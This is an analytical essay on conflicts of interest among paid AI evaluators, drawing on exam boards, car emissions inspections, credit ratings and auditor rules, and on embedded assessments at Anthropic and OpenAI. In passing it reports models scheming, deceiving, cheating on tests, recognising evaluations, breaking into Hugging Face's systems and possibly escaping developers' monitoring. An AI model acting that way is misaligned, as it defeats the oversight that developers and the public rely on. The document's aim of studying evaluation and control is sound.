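The A-level pass rate rose from 68.2 per cent in 1982 to 97.8 per cent in 2011. Coe, a researcher at Durham University, compared students with about the same average score on a separate reasoning test. Tes' *Past exam failures would get C now* reported that in 1988 such students averaged an F in A-level mathematics, an E in biology and geography, and a D in English literature, history and French. Those in 2005 averaged a C in all six subjects. Easier exams could explain this, but so could better teaching or more preparation for the exams. The comparison also doesn't show whether competition was responsible, since a single national board could have let its standards slip too.

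Malacova and Bell's *Changing boards* tested more directly, for GCSE English, whether schools that switch get better grades. Between 2000 and 2003 the average result on the study's scale rose by 0.17 at 465 schools that had changed syllabus and by 0.04 at 4,015 that had not. But in separate comparisons for 2002 and 2003, schools that had just switched did slightly worse than the others. Malacova and Bell concluded there was not enough evidence that switching helped. Their study came from Cambridge Assessment, which owned one of the competing boards. It also could not have detected a general decline in standards, because a school gains nothing by switching if every board has become equally lenient.

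Frontier Economics' *Understanding awarding organisations' commercial behaviour* (2015), which Ofqual commissioned, explains how the boards compete. The head of a subject usually chooses the board but doesn't manage the budget, so price hardly matters, and in one survey only 19 per cent of schools compared fees. Schools choose by the perceived quality of the syllabus. They seldom switch, because a new syllabus means new textbooks and lesson plans. Those that do switch do so mainly after a board makes a serious mistake, such as a marking error, or when a syllabus change means they have to replace these materials anyway. The probability that a client leaves, in the calculation above, is therefore low in most years and jumps when syllabuses change, which is when a board has most to gain from looking easy.

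No school that Frontier Economics interviewed said it looked for easier exams, and no board said it offered them. The consultancy called this "perhaps unsurprising", and still thought the regulator should guard against a race to the bottom as long as league tables put pressure on schools. *We need more competition between exam boards, not less*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, argues that lowering quality is not an obvious way to win customers, particularly when a regulator controls grading closely. That is a fair point about grades, but syllabuses are harder to compare, and the Committee, too, worried most about course content.

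Politicians disagreed about the remedy. The House of Commons Education Committee's *The administration of examinations for 15–19 year olds in England* (2012) argued that a single exam board would be disruptive and might raise fees and discourage innovation. It proposed one national syllabus for each subject, which every board could examine. The government replied that boards would still differ in how hard their questions were, and planned to give each core subject to one board. According to Parallel Parliament's *Curriculum and Exam Reform Debate* (2013), the education secretary, Michael Gove, abandoned that plan in February 2013 as "a step too far at this stage", although he still believed that competition had caused a race to the bottom.

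The English record contains good evidence that exam boards had a reason to be lenient and that at least one examiner used an easy course as a selling point, but no good estimate of how much competition lowered standards.

### How every state could be above average

Cannell, the physician who found that every state was reporting above-average test scores, blamed cheating and lax security. Linn, Graue and Sanders examined his claim in 1990 and found that outdated norms accounted for part of the pattern. A publisher sets a national average by giving its test to a sample of pupils from across the country, called the norm group, and then compares later pupils with that group for years. Scores had risen since the publishers tested their norm groups, so an ordinary class could beat the old average.

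Suppose the typical pupil gains two percentile points a year against the old norm group. After six years, the typical pupil scores at the 62nd percentile of that group, and a state whose pupils are exactly typical can truthfully report that they score well above the "national average". Outdated norms were only part of the explanation, because many schools also used the same version of a test year after year and teachers came to know what was in it.

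This could happen without anyone marking answers generously. A publisher that tests a new norm group spends money on something that makes its clients' results look worse, and those clients are free to buy a rival's test. The cost alone would be a reason to wait, so this doesn't prove that publishers delayed new norms to please school districts. The case still shows that leniency can come from something an evaluator neglects to do. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by comparing a new model with an outdated reference point, such as the performance of human experts who had no AI tools.

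### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors rely on the rating, but the company that issues the bond usually chooses and pays the agency. Dave and colleagues cite the agencies' record before the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent for AI evaluation. Agencies had given top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Those ratings alone are weak evidence of leniency, because many investors with no fees at stake also misjudged the housing market.

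Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that credit ratings went up after a third agency entered the market. The added competition improved the service for the companies that paid for the ratings, but *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) describes the result as a cost to society because investors got less accurate information. Ratings rose even though the established agencies had long histories and strong reputations to lose.

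### Vehicle emissions tests

Car inspections offer much more data. New York State requires emissions tests, which licensed private garages carry out. The driver chooses the garage and pays a price that the state fixes, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars more readily. Passing a faulty car is illegal, but it can win the garage years of repair work. Bennett and colleagues found that drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

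They analysed 28 million tests that more than 11,000 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in a garage's pass rate, or 0.09 after they adjusted for the cars' make, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, each extra rival meant that garages passed about one more in every hundred of the cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the usual effect.

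Garages in busy areas might have had more chances to learn from one another. To rule this out, Bennett and colleagues compared garages, and also cars, for which the temptation to be lenient should differ.

| Garages or cars compared | Change in pass rate per nearby rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Garages open to the public | +0.09 |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |
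| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About zero |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | About zero |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |

Nearby rivals had no such effect on a garage that tests only a university's own vans, which has no customers to lose. They also made no difference to the results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Both comparisons support the idea that garages are lenient because they fear losing customers.

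The comparison by age matters because cheating is easier on older cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the memory of the car's computer just before the test, but the car must then be driven for a while before the computer completes its checks again. A car from 2000 or earlier may take the test with two checks incomplete, but a newer car with only one, so the trick works less often on newer cars. Rivals had almost no effect on the pass rates of those newer cars. In AI evaluation, tests marked by a program are probably more like the newer cars, and an expert's overall judgement of risk is probably more like the older ones.

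New garages responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. They can't attract customers with an introductory price, and most of those that fail do so within two years. This is a concern for AI evaluation, where many firms are young, though a new evaluator can compete on price.

State auditors checked every garage at least once in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109, yet the practice continued. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a similar problem when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect, which Pierce and Snyder attribute at least partly to manipulation.

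### What happens when clients can't go elsewhere

The effects in New York may be small because most of the damage had already happened. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area and fixes their prices through public tenders. About half of the areas had only one firm. In 13 areas, the government held tenders to let in more firms, mostly because there were more cars to inspect.

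Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to compare pass rates at existing stations before and after a rival opened. The pass rate for the whole inspection, which covers emissions and safety, rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For emissions alone it rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so stations rejected about half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted to become known as easy while drivers still had no alternative. Air pollution measured nearby rose by about 20 per cent.

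The increase was largest where there had previously been only one firm in the area, and further rivals added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had many competing stations, they found almost no effect of competition. A plausible explanation for the New York result is that one more garage changes little once most garages are lenient.

Their model also explains why two firms don't just agree to be strict. The firms share a fixed number of customers, and both would be better off if neither risked its licence by being lenient. But if one becomes lenient and takes the other's customers, the other has a strong reason to follow. In the model, the firms end up either both strict or both lenient. In Chile, firms were usually lenient once competition began.

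Drivers in the areas with a single firm also paid for their own inspections, so payment alone doesn't explain the difference. The difference appeared when drivers could choose between examiners. A sole inspector has almost no risk of losing customers, so even a small chance of losing its licence is enough to keep it honest. The Chilean study didn't test what would happen if somebody else paid the inspector. That requires an experiment like the one with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

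Its results also bear on the objection that clients need examiners to find real faults. Drivers have a strong reason to want working brakes, but stations passed more cars on safety as well as on emissions, by about 5 points each. Accident rates did not detectably rise, possibly because drivers noticed the faults anyway and had them repaired or drove more carefully. Pollution rose because it mostly harms people other than the driver. By analogy, a lenient AI evaluator may do little damage when the developer will soon learn of a fault from its own customers, but it can do far more when the fault harms the public.

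Chilean drivers must have their cars inspected, but most outside evaluation of AI is voluntary. Even a sole evaluator could lose a client, because the developer could decide not to be evaluated. Reducing the number of evaluators would therefore achieve less in AI than in car inspection unless the law also required developers to be evaluated.

### The evidence from AI evaluators

There is much less evidence about AI evaluators. Dave and colleagues ran a version of their simulated market in which the evaluator was a company that earned fees from developers. Developers could pay to submit up to ten versions of a model in each round and keep the best score. The simulation also gave paying developers a head start on new benchmarks by moving their estimates of the scoring weights 70 per cent of the way towards the true weights. Some developers had a richer parent company and could afford more submissions.

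They compared this market with the ordinary one in two pairs of runs in which language models made the main decisions. With the paid evaluator, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction was 0.011 wider in one pair and 0.008 wider in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers as a group put slightly less of their budgets into safety. One developer gained about eight percentage points of market share while cutting its safety spending, apparently because it was well placed to use the extra submissions.

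Two pairs of runs can suggest the direction of an effect but not its size. Dave and colleagues also removed the usual delay before developers see results, which makes the effect as large as possible. More fundamentally, a formula produces every score, so the simulated evaluator never decides to be lenient. The simulation also leaves out evaluators' reputations, which are the main restraint on leniency in the argument. It therefore tests what happens when an evaluator sells extra attempts and early information, but it can't show whether a real evaluator would soften a judgement to keep a client.

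Evaluators that depend on developers do produce unfavourable findings. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the system card for the version it released. The AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked had attempted to cheat, and Apollo Research's joint study with OpenAI included a caveat about models recognising tests.

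These examples are enough to reject the idea that paid or dependent evaluators always give developers what they want. They don't show how often an evaluator softens a report. Suppose an evaluator softens three in every ten reports that ought to be harsh. The chance that three such reports in a row all come out harsh is still

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

Three published criticisms would therefore be weak evidence against leniency on that scale. Readers also see only published reports and can't compare them with earlier drafts. And if Leicht is right that alarming findings can suit developers, an evaluator may risk less by publishing a dramatic report about scheming than a dull one about weak security.

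Researchers could use the New York method to compare evaluators that take developers' fees with evaluators that don't, when both test the same models. They could also check whether reports become milder as new evaluators enter the market. But there are few developers and evaluators, and the evaluators use different methods, so leniency would be hard to distinguish from honest disagreement. Researchers could test for leniency more directly by training a serious fault into a model, giving the model to several evaluators without disclosing the fault, and counting how many report it. An evaluator might miss the fault through lack of skill, so researchers would also need to give the same evaluator similar models under different payment arrangements.

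## Selling both the test and the preparation for it

An evaluator that also sells other services to a developer can lose far more than its testing fee if the developer dislikes the result. A consulting firm might earn $2 million a year from evaluating a developer's models and $20 million from helping the developer sell them. This conflict would remain even if a government paid for the evaluations, because the firm would still want to keep the $20 million.

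Some evaluators also sell preparation for their own tests, such as practice questions or training data. This gives them a reason to write tests on which preparation raises scores, because customers would otherwise stop buying it.

### What other business does to the incentive to be honest

The earlier calculation of how likely exposure must be to keep an evaluator honest can include other business. The figures are again invented. Suppose an evaluator has five clients, and each brings in $2 million of future profit from evaluations. One of them also buys other services. After a harsh report, that client cancels everything with probability 0.3. If the other services are worth $20 million, a harsh report has an expected cost of

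0.3 × ($2 million + $20 million) = $6.6 million

If being exposed as lenient would lose the evaluator all its evaluation work, worth $10 million, it earns more by being honest only if the chance of exposure is above 66 per cent. If it did not sell the other services, the threshold would be 6 per cent.

| Profit from other services to the client | Threshold if exposure costs only the evaluation work | Threshold if exposure costs everything |
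|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% |
| $5 million | 21% | 14% |
| $20 million | 66% | 22% |
| $40 million | Honesty never pays | 25% |

The middle column is probably closer to the truth, because a developer that benefited from a lenient report has little reason to cancel its other contracts when the leniency becomes known.

### Test publishers and their practice books

For decades, textbook publishers owned the main American achievement tests. McGraw Hill owned the publisher of TerraNova and the California Achievement Tests, Houghton Mifflin owned the publisher of the Iowa tests, and Harcourt owned the Stanford tests. A school district could buy its reading books from the same company that tested its pupils' reading.

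McGraw Hill also sold Scoring High, a series of workbooks that prepared pupils for particular tests. According to the catalogue entry for McGraw Hill's *Scoring High on the TerraNova CTBS, Student Edition, Grade 3*, each book "presents a model of the TerraNova that the students will be taking". McGraw Hill's *Scoring High on the California Achievement Tests (CAT) 2007* includes a complete practice test. According to the bookseller Rainbow Resource's *Scoring High*, each workbook contains about 20 to 30 tests, and pupils fill in answer bubbles on the page.

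Some of this practice is harmless, since a child who has never seen an answer sheet may lose marks for reasons unrelated to reading ability. But children who use a workbook that copies a test's format also learn the narrow skill that apparently inflated scores in the 1991 school study.

The series also covered the Iowa tests, which belonged to a competitor, in books such as *Scoring High on the ITBS, Student Edition, Grade 5*. McGraw Hill could therefore closely imitate a test it didn't own, so the resemblance between its TerraNova workbook and TerraNova is not evidence that the workbook's writers saw confidential questions. The catalogues show only that the company sold both the test and the workbook.

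Owning both products gave McGraw Hill an interest in how the test changed. A radically new format each year, as Neal recommends for judging teachers, would have made practice books much less useful. But a test that never changed would have let schools keep using their old workbooks. McGraw Hill would have profited most by changing the test just enough to sell a new edition. This is an inference from the incentives, and the catalogues don't show that McGraw Hill did this.

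### The Pearson Foundation settlement

The British company Pearson sold textbooks and courses in the United States and wrote New York State's school tests under a contract worth about $32 million. In 2011 The New York Times reported that the Pearson Foundation, a charity linked to the company, had paid for state education officials to attend conferences abroad. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, opened an inquiry, and in December 2013 the foundation agreed to pay $7.7 million, most of it for training teachers.

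Schneiderman's office found that the charitable foundation had helped develop courses that Pearson intended to sell for the Common Core, a new set of school standards. Pearson had expected profits of tens of millions of dollars. Until 2012 the foundation's board had consisted entirely of Pearson executives. The foundation and the company said they had acted lawfully and with good intentions, but admitted their relationship could have been clearer.

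The settlement concerned the use of a charity's resources for a company's benefit. It did not establish that the trips had won Pearson any contract, or that Pearson had slanted a test. In the spring of 2013, teachers complained that some reading passages in New York's new English tests also appeared in Pearson's textbooks. This complaint was more relevant to the conflict between selling tests and selling preparation, because pupils who had studied those books would have had an advantage. But publishers often take passages from the same published literature, so the overlap could have been accidental.

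### Data companies that rank models

AI developers buy training data from companies that employ people to write questions, answer them and judge models' answers. Some of these companies also publish rankings of models. Scale AI does both, and its SEAL leaderboards, which use private test sets, rank models from Meta and its competitors. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work.

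Mercor recruits professionals such as lawyers and doctors to produce training material for AI developers. In 2025 it launched APEX, a benchmark that ranks models on tasks from law, medicine, consulting and investment banking. Developers that buy Mercor's data may therefore train their models on work by the same kinds of professionals, and possibly the same individuals, who write and mark APEX.

Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, warn about this arrangement, with Scale AI as their main example. A data company could design a ranking around its customers' strengths, or sell training questions that resemble its test questions. But they argue that a ranking can favour customers even if nobody intends it and no question leaks. This can happen when the same people write the training answers and judge the test answers, because a model trained on their work has learned their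 preferences.

To simulate this, Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two data companies' staff. Each model answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had both copies answer 805 new questions. GPT-4o and Claude judged which copy had answered better.

| Judge | Chose the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Chose the copy trained on Claude's answers |
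|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

The two copies did about equally well with GPT-4o as judge, but the copy trained on Claude's answers was clearly ahead with Claude as judge. The difference between the judges is 11.6 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 2.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.5 per cent for Claude, and suggest that the gap may reflect differences in how the two models judge. But both figures are the same difference of 93 votes divided by different totals. The experiment can't show which judge was biased. Claude may have favoured its own style, or the copy trained on Claude's answers may have been better and GPT-4o may have underrated it.

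The effect is probably smaller at a real data company, where thousands of people with different tastes write the answers. It should also be small for questions with a single correct answer. Maini was affiliated with DatologyAI, which itself sells data curation to companies that train models. The article recommends that evaluators declare their financial ties and that different organisations handle training and evaluation.

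### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Accenture, a large consulting company, is the clearest example in AI of an evaluator that does other business with its client. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and would train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's model, Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's programmers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in what Anthropic's chief executive called "our largest ever deployment". The companies also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments.

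Nine months later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would fund the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding once that exists.

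Such funding would not remove the conflict that comes from the partnership. Suppose Faculty found that Claude sometimes deletes customers' files and conceals it. A public report could lead a bank to cancel a project that Accenture was building on Claude. Accenture would lose the income from that project even if Anthropic welcomed the criticism and hired Faculty again.

Accenture is also far less dependent on one developer than a small evaluator would be. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year. If Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly instalments, each would be about 0.3 per cent of that. Accenture can also sell its customers other developers' models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. This makes a quarrel with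 Anthropic easier to survive, but a finding that made customers wary of all advanced models would hurt both partnerships.

Knowing Accenture's income from Claude projects would help to settle how serious the conflict is, but the partnership announcement gives no figure. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reported that Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading after the evaluation deal, though investors may have welcomed the closer relationship with Anthropic more than the evaluation work.

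Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the standard used. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and it warns against financial or operational dependence. A company of Accenture's size could meet the standard on dependence. But the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further and says that embedded evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. The Forum published the letter on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal.

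Accenture appears to fail that condition, unless "significant", which the letter doesn't define, refers to a share of total income. That would be a poor measure, because a very large company could do almost any amount of business with a developer and still pass. A better measure would compare the evaluator's other business with the developer to the evaluation fee, which would show whether the evaluator has more to lose from that business than from the evaluation.

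### Goodfire and Apollo Research at OpenAI

Goodfire makes tools for examining how AI models work internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it in November 2026 as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire will use its own platform to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

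That work may be valuable, and private advice on how to fix a model doesn't need to be independent. It would be a problem if the public treated the same work as an outside judgement. If Goodfire helped OpenAI correct a fault during training and then assessed whether the fault was gone, Goodfire would be evaluating its own work.

Goodfire also has ties to both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Mowshowitz cites a report that the possible price was more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the shares, and the announcements include no information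 on whether it has any control over Goodfire.

Hoping to be bought by OpenAI would give Goodfire a reason to please it, while investment from one of OpenAI's rivals could give Goodfire a reason to be harsh. Outsiders can't assume the two influences cancel out, because they can't tell how strong either one is. If the report is right that Goodfire refused a takeover, that is some evidence that it values its independence.

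Apollo Research has a conflict of interest because it sells Watcher, a tool for supervising coding agents, while also assessing OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI is giving Apollo access to monitoring systems for this purpose.

If Apollo reports that a developer's safeguards miss dangerous behaviour, companies that use the developer's agents have a reason to buy Watcher. If the developer might buy Watcher too, Apollo also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Apollo's published norms rule out other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates, but a software sale is neither. The conflict would be much smaller if Apollo promised not to sell Watcher to developers it assesses, although Apollo would still have an incentive to find weak safeguards.

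### What financial auditors may not sell

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limits what auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Congress passed it in response to the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron. Arthur Andersen had been both Enron's auditor and one of its consultants, and in 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work.

Under the Act, an auditor can't provide the following services to a public company while auditing it:

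- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or human resources work
- investment services, such as broking or investment banking
- legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit

The audit regulator can add to the list. Auditors may provide other services, including most tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. A separate US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars auditors from direct business relationships with their clients, except for providing permitted professional services or buying the client's products as an ordinary customer.

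Most of these rules rest on the principles that an auditor shouldn't check its own work, act as the client's management or advocate, or share a commercial interest with the client. One can apply the same principles to AI evaluators, though no law does.

| Evaluator | Other business or tie | Closest rule for auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, Mercor | Sell training data to developers whose models they rank | No bookkeeping for an audit client |
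| Accenture | Develops and sells products with Anthropic | No direct business relationship with a client |
| Goodfire | Helps OpenAI debug training runs | No checking of one's own work |
| Goodfire | Took investment from Anthropic, OpenAI's rival | No close match, since the rules mainly concern ties to the client |
| Apollo Research | Sells software that monitors AI agents | No designing of a client's financial systems, which would matter only if an assessed developer bought the software |

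Accenture's arrangement would break the auditors' rules more clearly than the others. Using Claude Code as an ordinary customer could be acceptable, but selling joint products would not be. Transluce's unpaid pilot at OpenAI raises none of these problems.

### The case for letting evaluators do other work

Evaluators gain expertise from the same work that creates their conflict of interest. People who have produced training data know how a model can learn a test's format without learning the subject. Goodfire developed its tools as a commercial product, and Accenture sees how large organisations use models in practice, which Anthropic lists as a benefit of the partnership. Scale AI, a data company, employed people to write GSM1k, the audit test that exposed inflated arithmetic scores. A strict separation between training and evaluation might have prevented the company from producing this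 test, one of the best early checks on training.

Other income can also make an evaluator less dependent on evaluation fees. A company that sells monitoring software to hundreds of banks can more easily afford to lose a developer as a client than one whose only income is developers' fees.

Research on auditors gives this objection some support. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that, among companies in financial distress, auditors that earned more from other services were not significantly less likely to warn that a company might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) found that companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had to correct their accounts less often. Auditors may have learned something useful from the tax work, but well-run companies may also buy more advice. Both studies used data from before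 or around the 2002 reform, when auditors already faced lawsuits and professional discipline that AI evaluators mostly don't.

The objection is strong against a ban on all commercial work by evaluators, but much weaker against the auditors' rule, which limits only what an auditor sells to its own clients. Auditors still sell consulting to other companies, and their staff still learn from it. Under a similar rule, Accenture could sell Claude projects and evaluate a developer it has no partnership with, and Scale AI could sell data and rank only models from developers that don't buy it.

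The small number of developers makes this harder in AI. Suppose there are seven developers and five equally capable evaluators, and each evaluator sells other services to four developers chosen at random. The chance that a particular developer has at least one evaluator with no such tie is

1 − (4/7)⁵ ≈ 0.94

If each evaluator sells to six of the seven, the chance falls to about 54 per cent. In reality evaluators specialise, so the only one with the right skills may have a conflict. An evaluator that sells to one developer and tests its rivals also has a reason to be hard on them, a problem that rules based on client relationships don't address.

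A limit on fees is a possible compromise. In the European Union, an auditor's fees for permitted other services to a client can't exceed 70 per cent of its average audit fees from that client over the previous three years. In the example at the start of this section, a similar limit on profits would cut the other services from $20 million to $1.4 million. The threshold for honesty would then be

0.3 × ($2 million + $1.4 million) / $10 million ≈ 10%

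instead of 66 per cent. The evaluator could still do some advisory work and learn from it. But a limit based on money can't prevent an evaluator from checking its own repairs, because even a small debugging contract creates that problem. For such work a ban is the better rule: whoever helps to train or repair a model should leave the public assessment of that model to somebody else.

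## Dependence on access and permission to publish

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs things only the developer can provide. It needs early access to test a model before release. To judge how the developer supervises its own AI agents, it needs to see internal systems and talk to the people who run them. It usually signs a confidentiality agreement first, so it may need the developer's consent to publish its findings. It also can't check later whether the developer has fixed a fault unless the developer invites it back.

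Suppose two charities assess the same developer every year without taking a fee. The law guarantees the first charity access, but the developer can shut out the second. If both find that the developer's monitoring misses a whole class of dangerous behaviour, the first loses little by saying so plainly, while the second may lose its access and perhaps the donors who support it because of that access.

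Even an evaluator that cares only about safety has a reason to be cautious. Suppose the second charity finds two serious faults a year that nobody else would find, and a harsh report adds 0.3 to the probability that the developer shuts it out for five years. The report then has an expected cost of

0.3 × 2 × 5 = 3 future discoveries

An evaluator's staff could sincerely believe that softening one report does more good than harm. But the same argument will apply next year, and an evaluator that accepts it every time will keep its access without ever publishing anything the developer dislikes.

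### What outsiders miss without access

Until recently, external evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while a developer uses a model internally. Many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for instance whether its monitoring covers every use and what staff do after an alarm.

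An evaluator who sees only the finished model also can't see how its behaviour changed during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent early in one stage of training to over 20 per cent later. If the model then stops writing this down, the evaluator may not notice the behaviour at all.

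A developer can also give an evaluator most of what it needs but withhold something important. When METR reviewed how OpenAI had estimated the worst-case risks of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI did not share the thresholds at which it would consider a risk high, or the reasoning behind them. METR (2025) counted five of six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth, on clear criteria for high risk, as only partly addressed. METR could therefore comment on how OpenAI had measured the risks, but not on whether its thresholds were appropriate.

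Control over publication can distort the public record even if every published report is honest. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments and four produce harsh reports. If developers block two of the harsh reports, the public sees two harsh reports out of eight, or 25 per cent instead of 40. If the public knows that ten assessments took place, it can work out that the true share is between 20 and 40 per cent. A rule that evaluators must announce every assessment is therefore useful, even if the developer can block the report.

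### The first embedded assessments

In March 2026 METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues describe as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. A METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its security and its monitoring of AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR wrote that one would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

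METR also assessed the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaping their developers' control. The four companies gave it confidential information and let it publish without their approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR did not mark every place where it had removed supporting details, so readers had to trust its judgement of what was important.

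The second embedded assessment followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so they could clear up questions about earlier drafts.

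The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine some of the infrastructure data. There was also too much material for them to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of its scope and terms. The published report still described the gaps in access and the significance of the redactions.

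### The September pledges and the White House accord

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. They would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

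OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors ten days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A delay makes sense for a security weakness, because early publication could help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company tested its model badly, because attackers can't use that information.

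OpenAI also made commitments under the White House accord and later said its November pilots fulfilled them. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but considers Altman's pledge a much stronger commitment and notes that OpenAI did not mention the pledge when announcing the pilots.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, who helped found Apollo Research, was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

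Judging by the allegations that Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out to answer in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they were accused of mishandling confidential information. Somebody had told The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. There were also questions about the researchers' contacts with outsiders, Wang's access to an executive's email, and a board-level memo. If the researchers had leaked secrets or read an executive's private messages, most companies would consider that grounds for dismissal.

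The researchers deny the leak and say the article damaged their work. According to their letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for outside investigations while Korbak took part in one, and he tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use the executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end her access. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The researchers also write that nobody had raised the memo with them.

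The letter does not quote OpenAI's reasons, and an account by the people dismissed can't settle whether the company was right. But the dismissals could affect evaluators either way. An employee who has seen a colleague lose his job after working closely with METR may say less to the next evaluator, especially if the rules on such contacts are unclear. Korbak et al. write that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak, though they give no examples. Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing.

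The three also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access. OpenAI did not drop METR, which was one of the four organisations it chose in November. The dispute over narrower access continues.

### How often harsh findings have cost an evaluator its access

METR also returned to Anthropic in October to independently assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR lists the resulting report among its main publications. The report found a significant speed-up, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report prompted concern about how close leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

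METR found weaknesses at Anthropic in March and investigated an embarrassing incident at OpenAI in the summer, and both companies worked with it again within months. This is evidence against the fear that developers shut out critics, but it is limited because both chief executives had just made public promises, and excluding the best-known evaluator that autumn would have looked bad. A developer can also respond to criticism by offering narrower terms, which outsiders are less likely to notice than a refusal.

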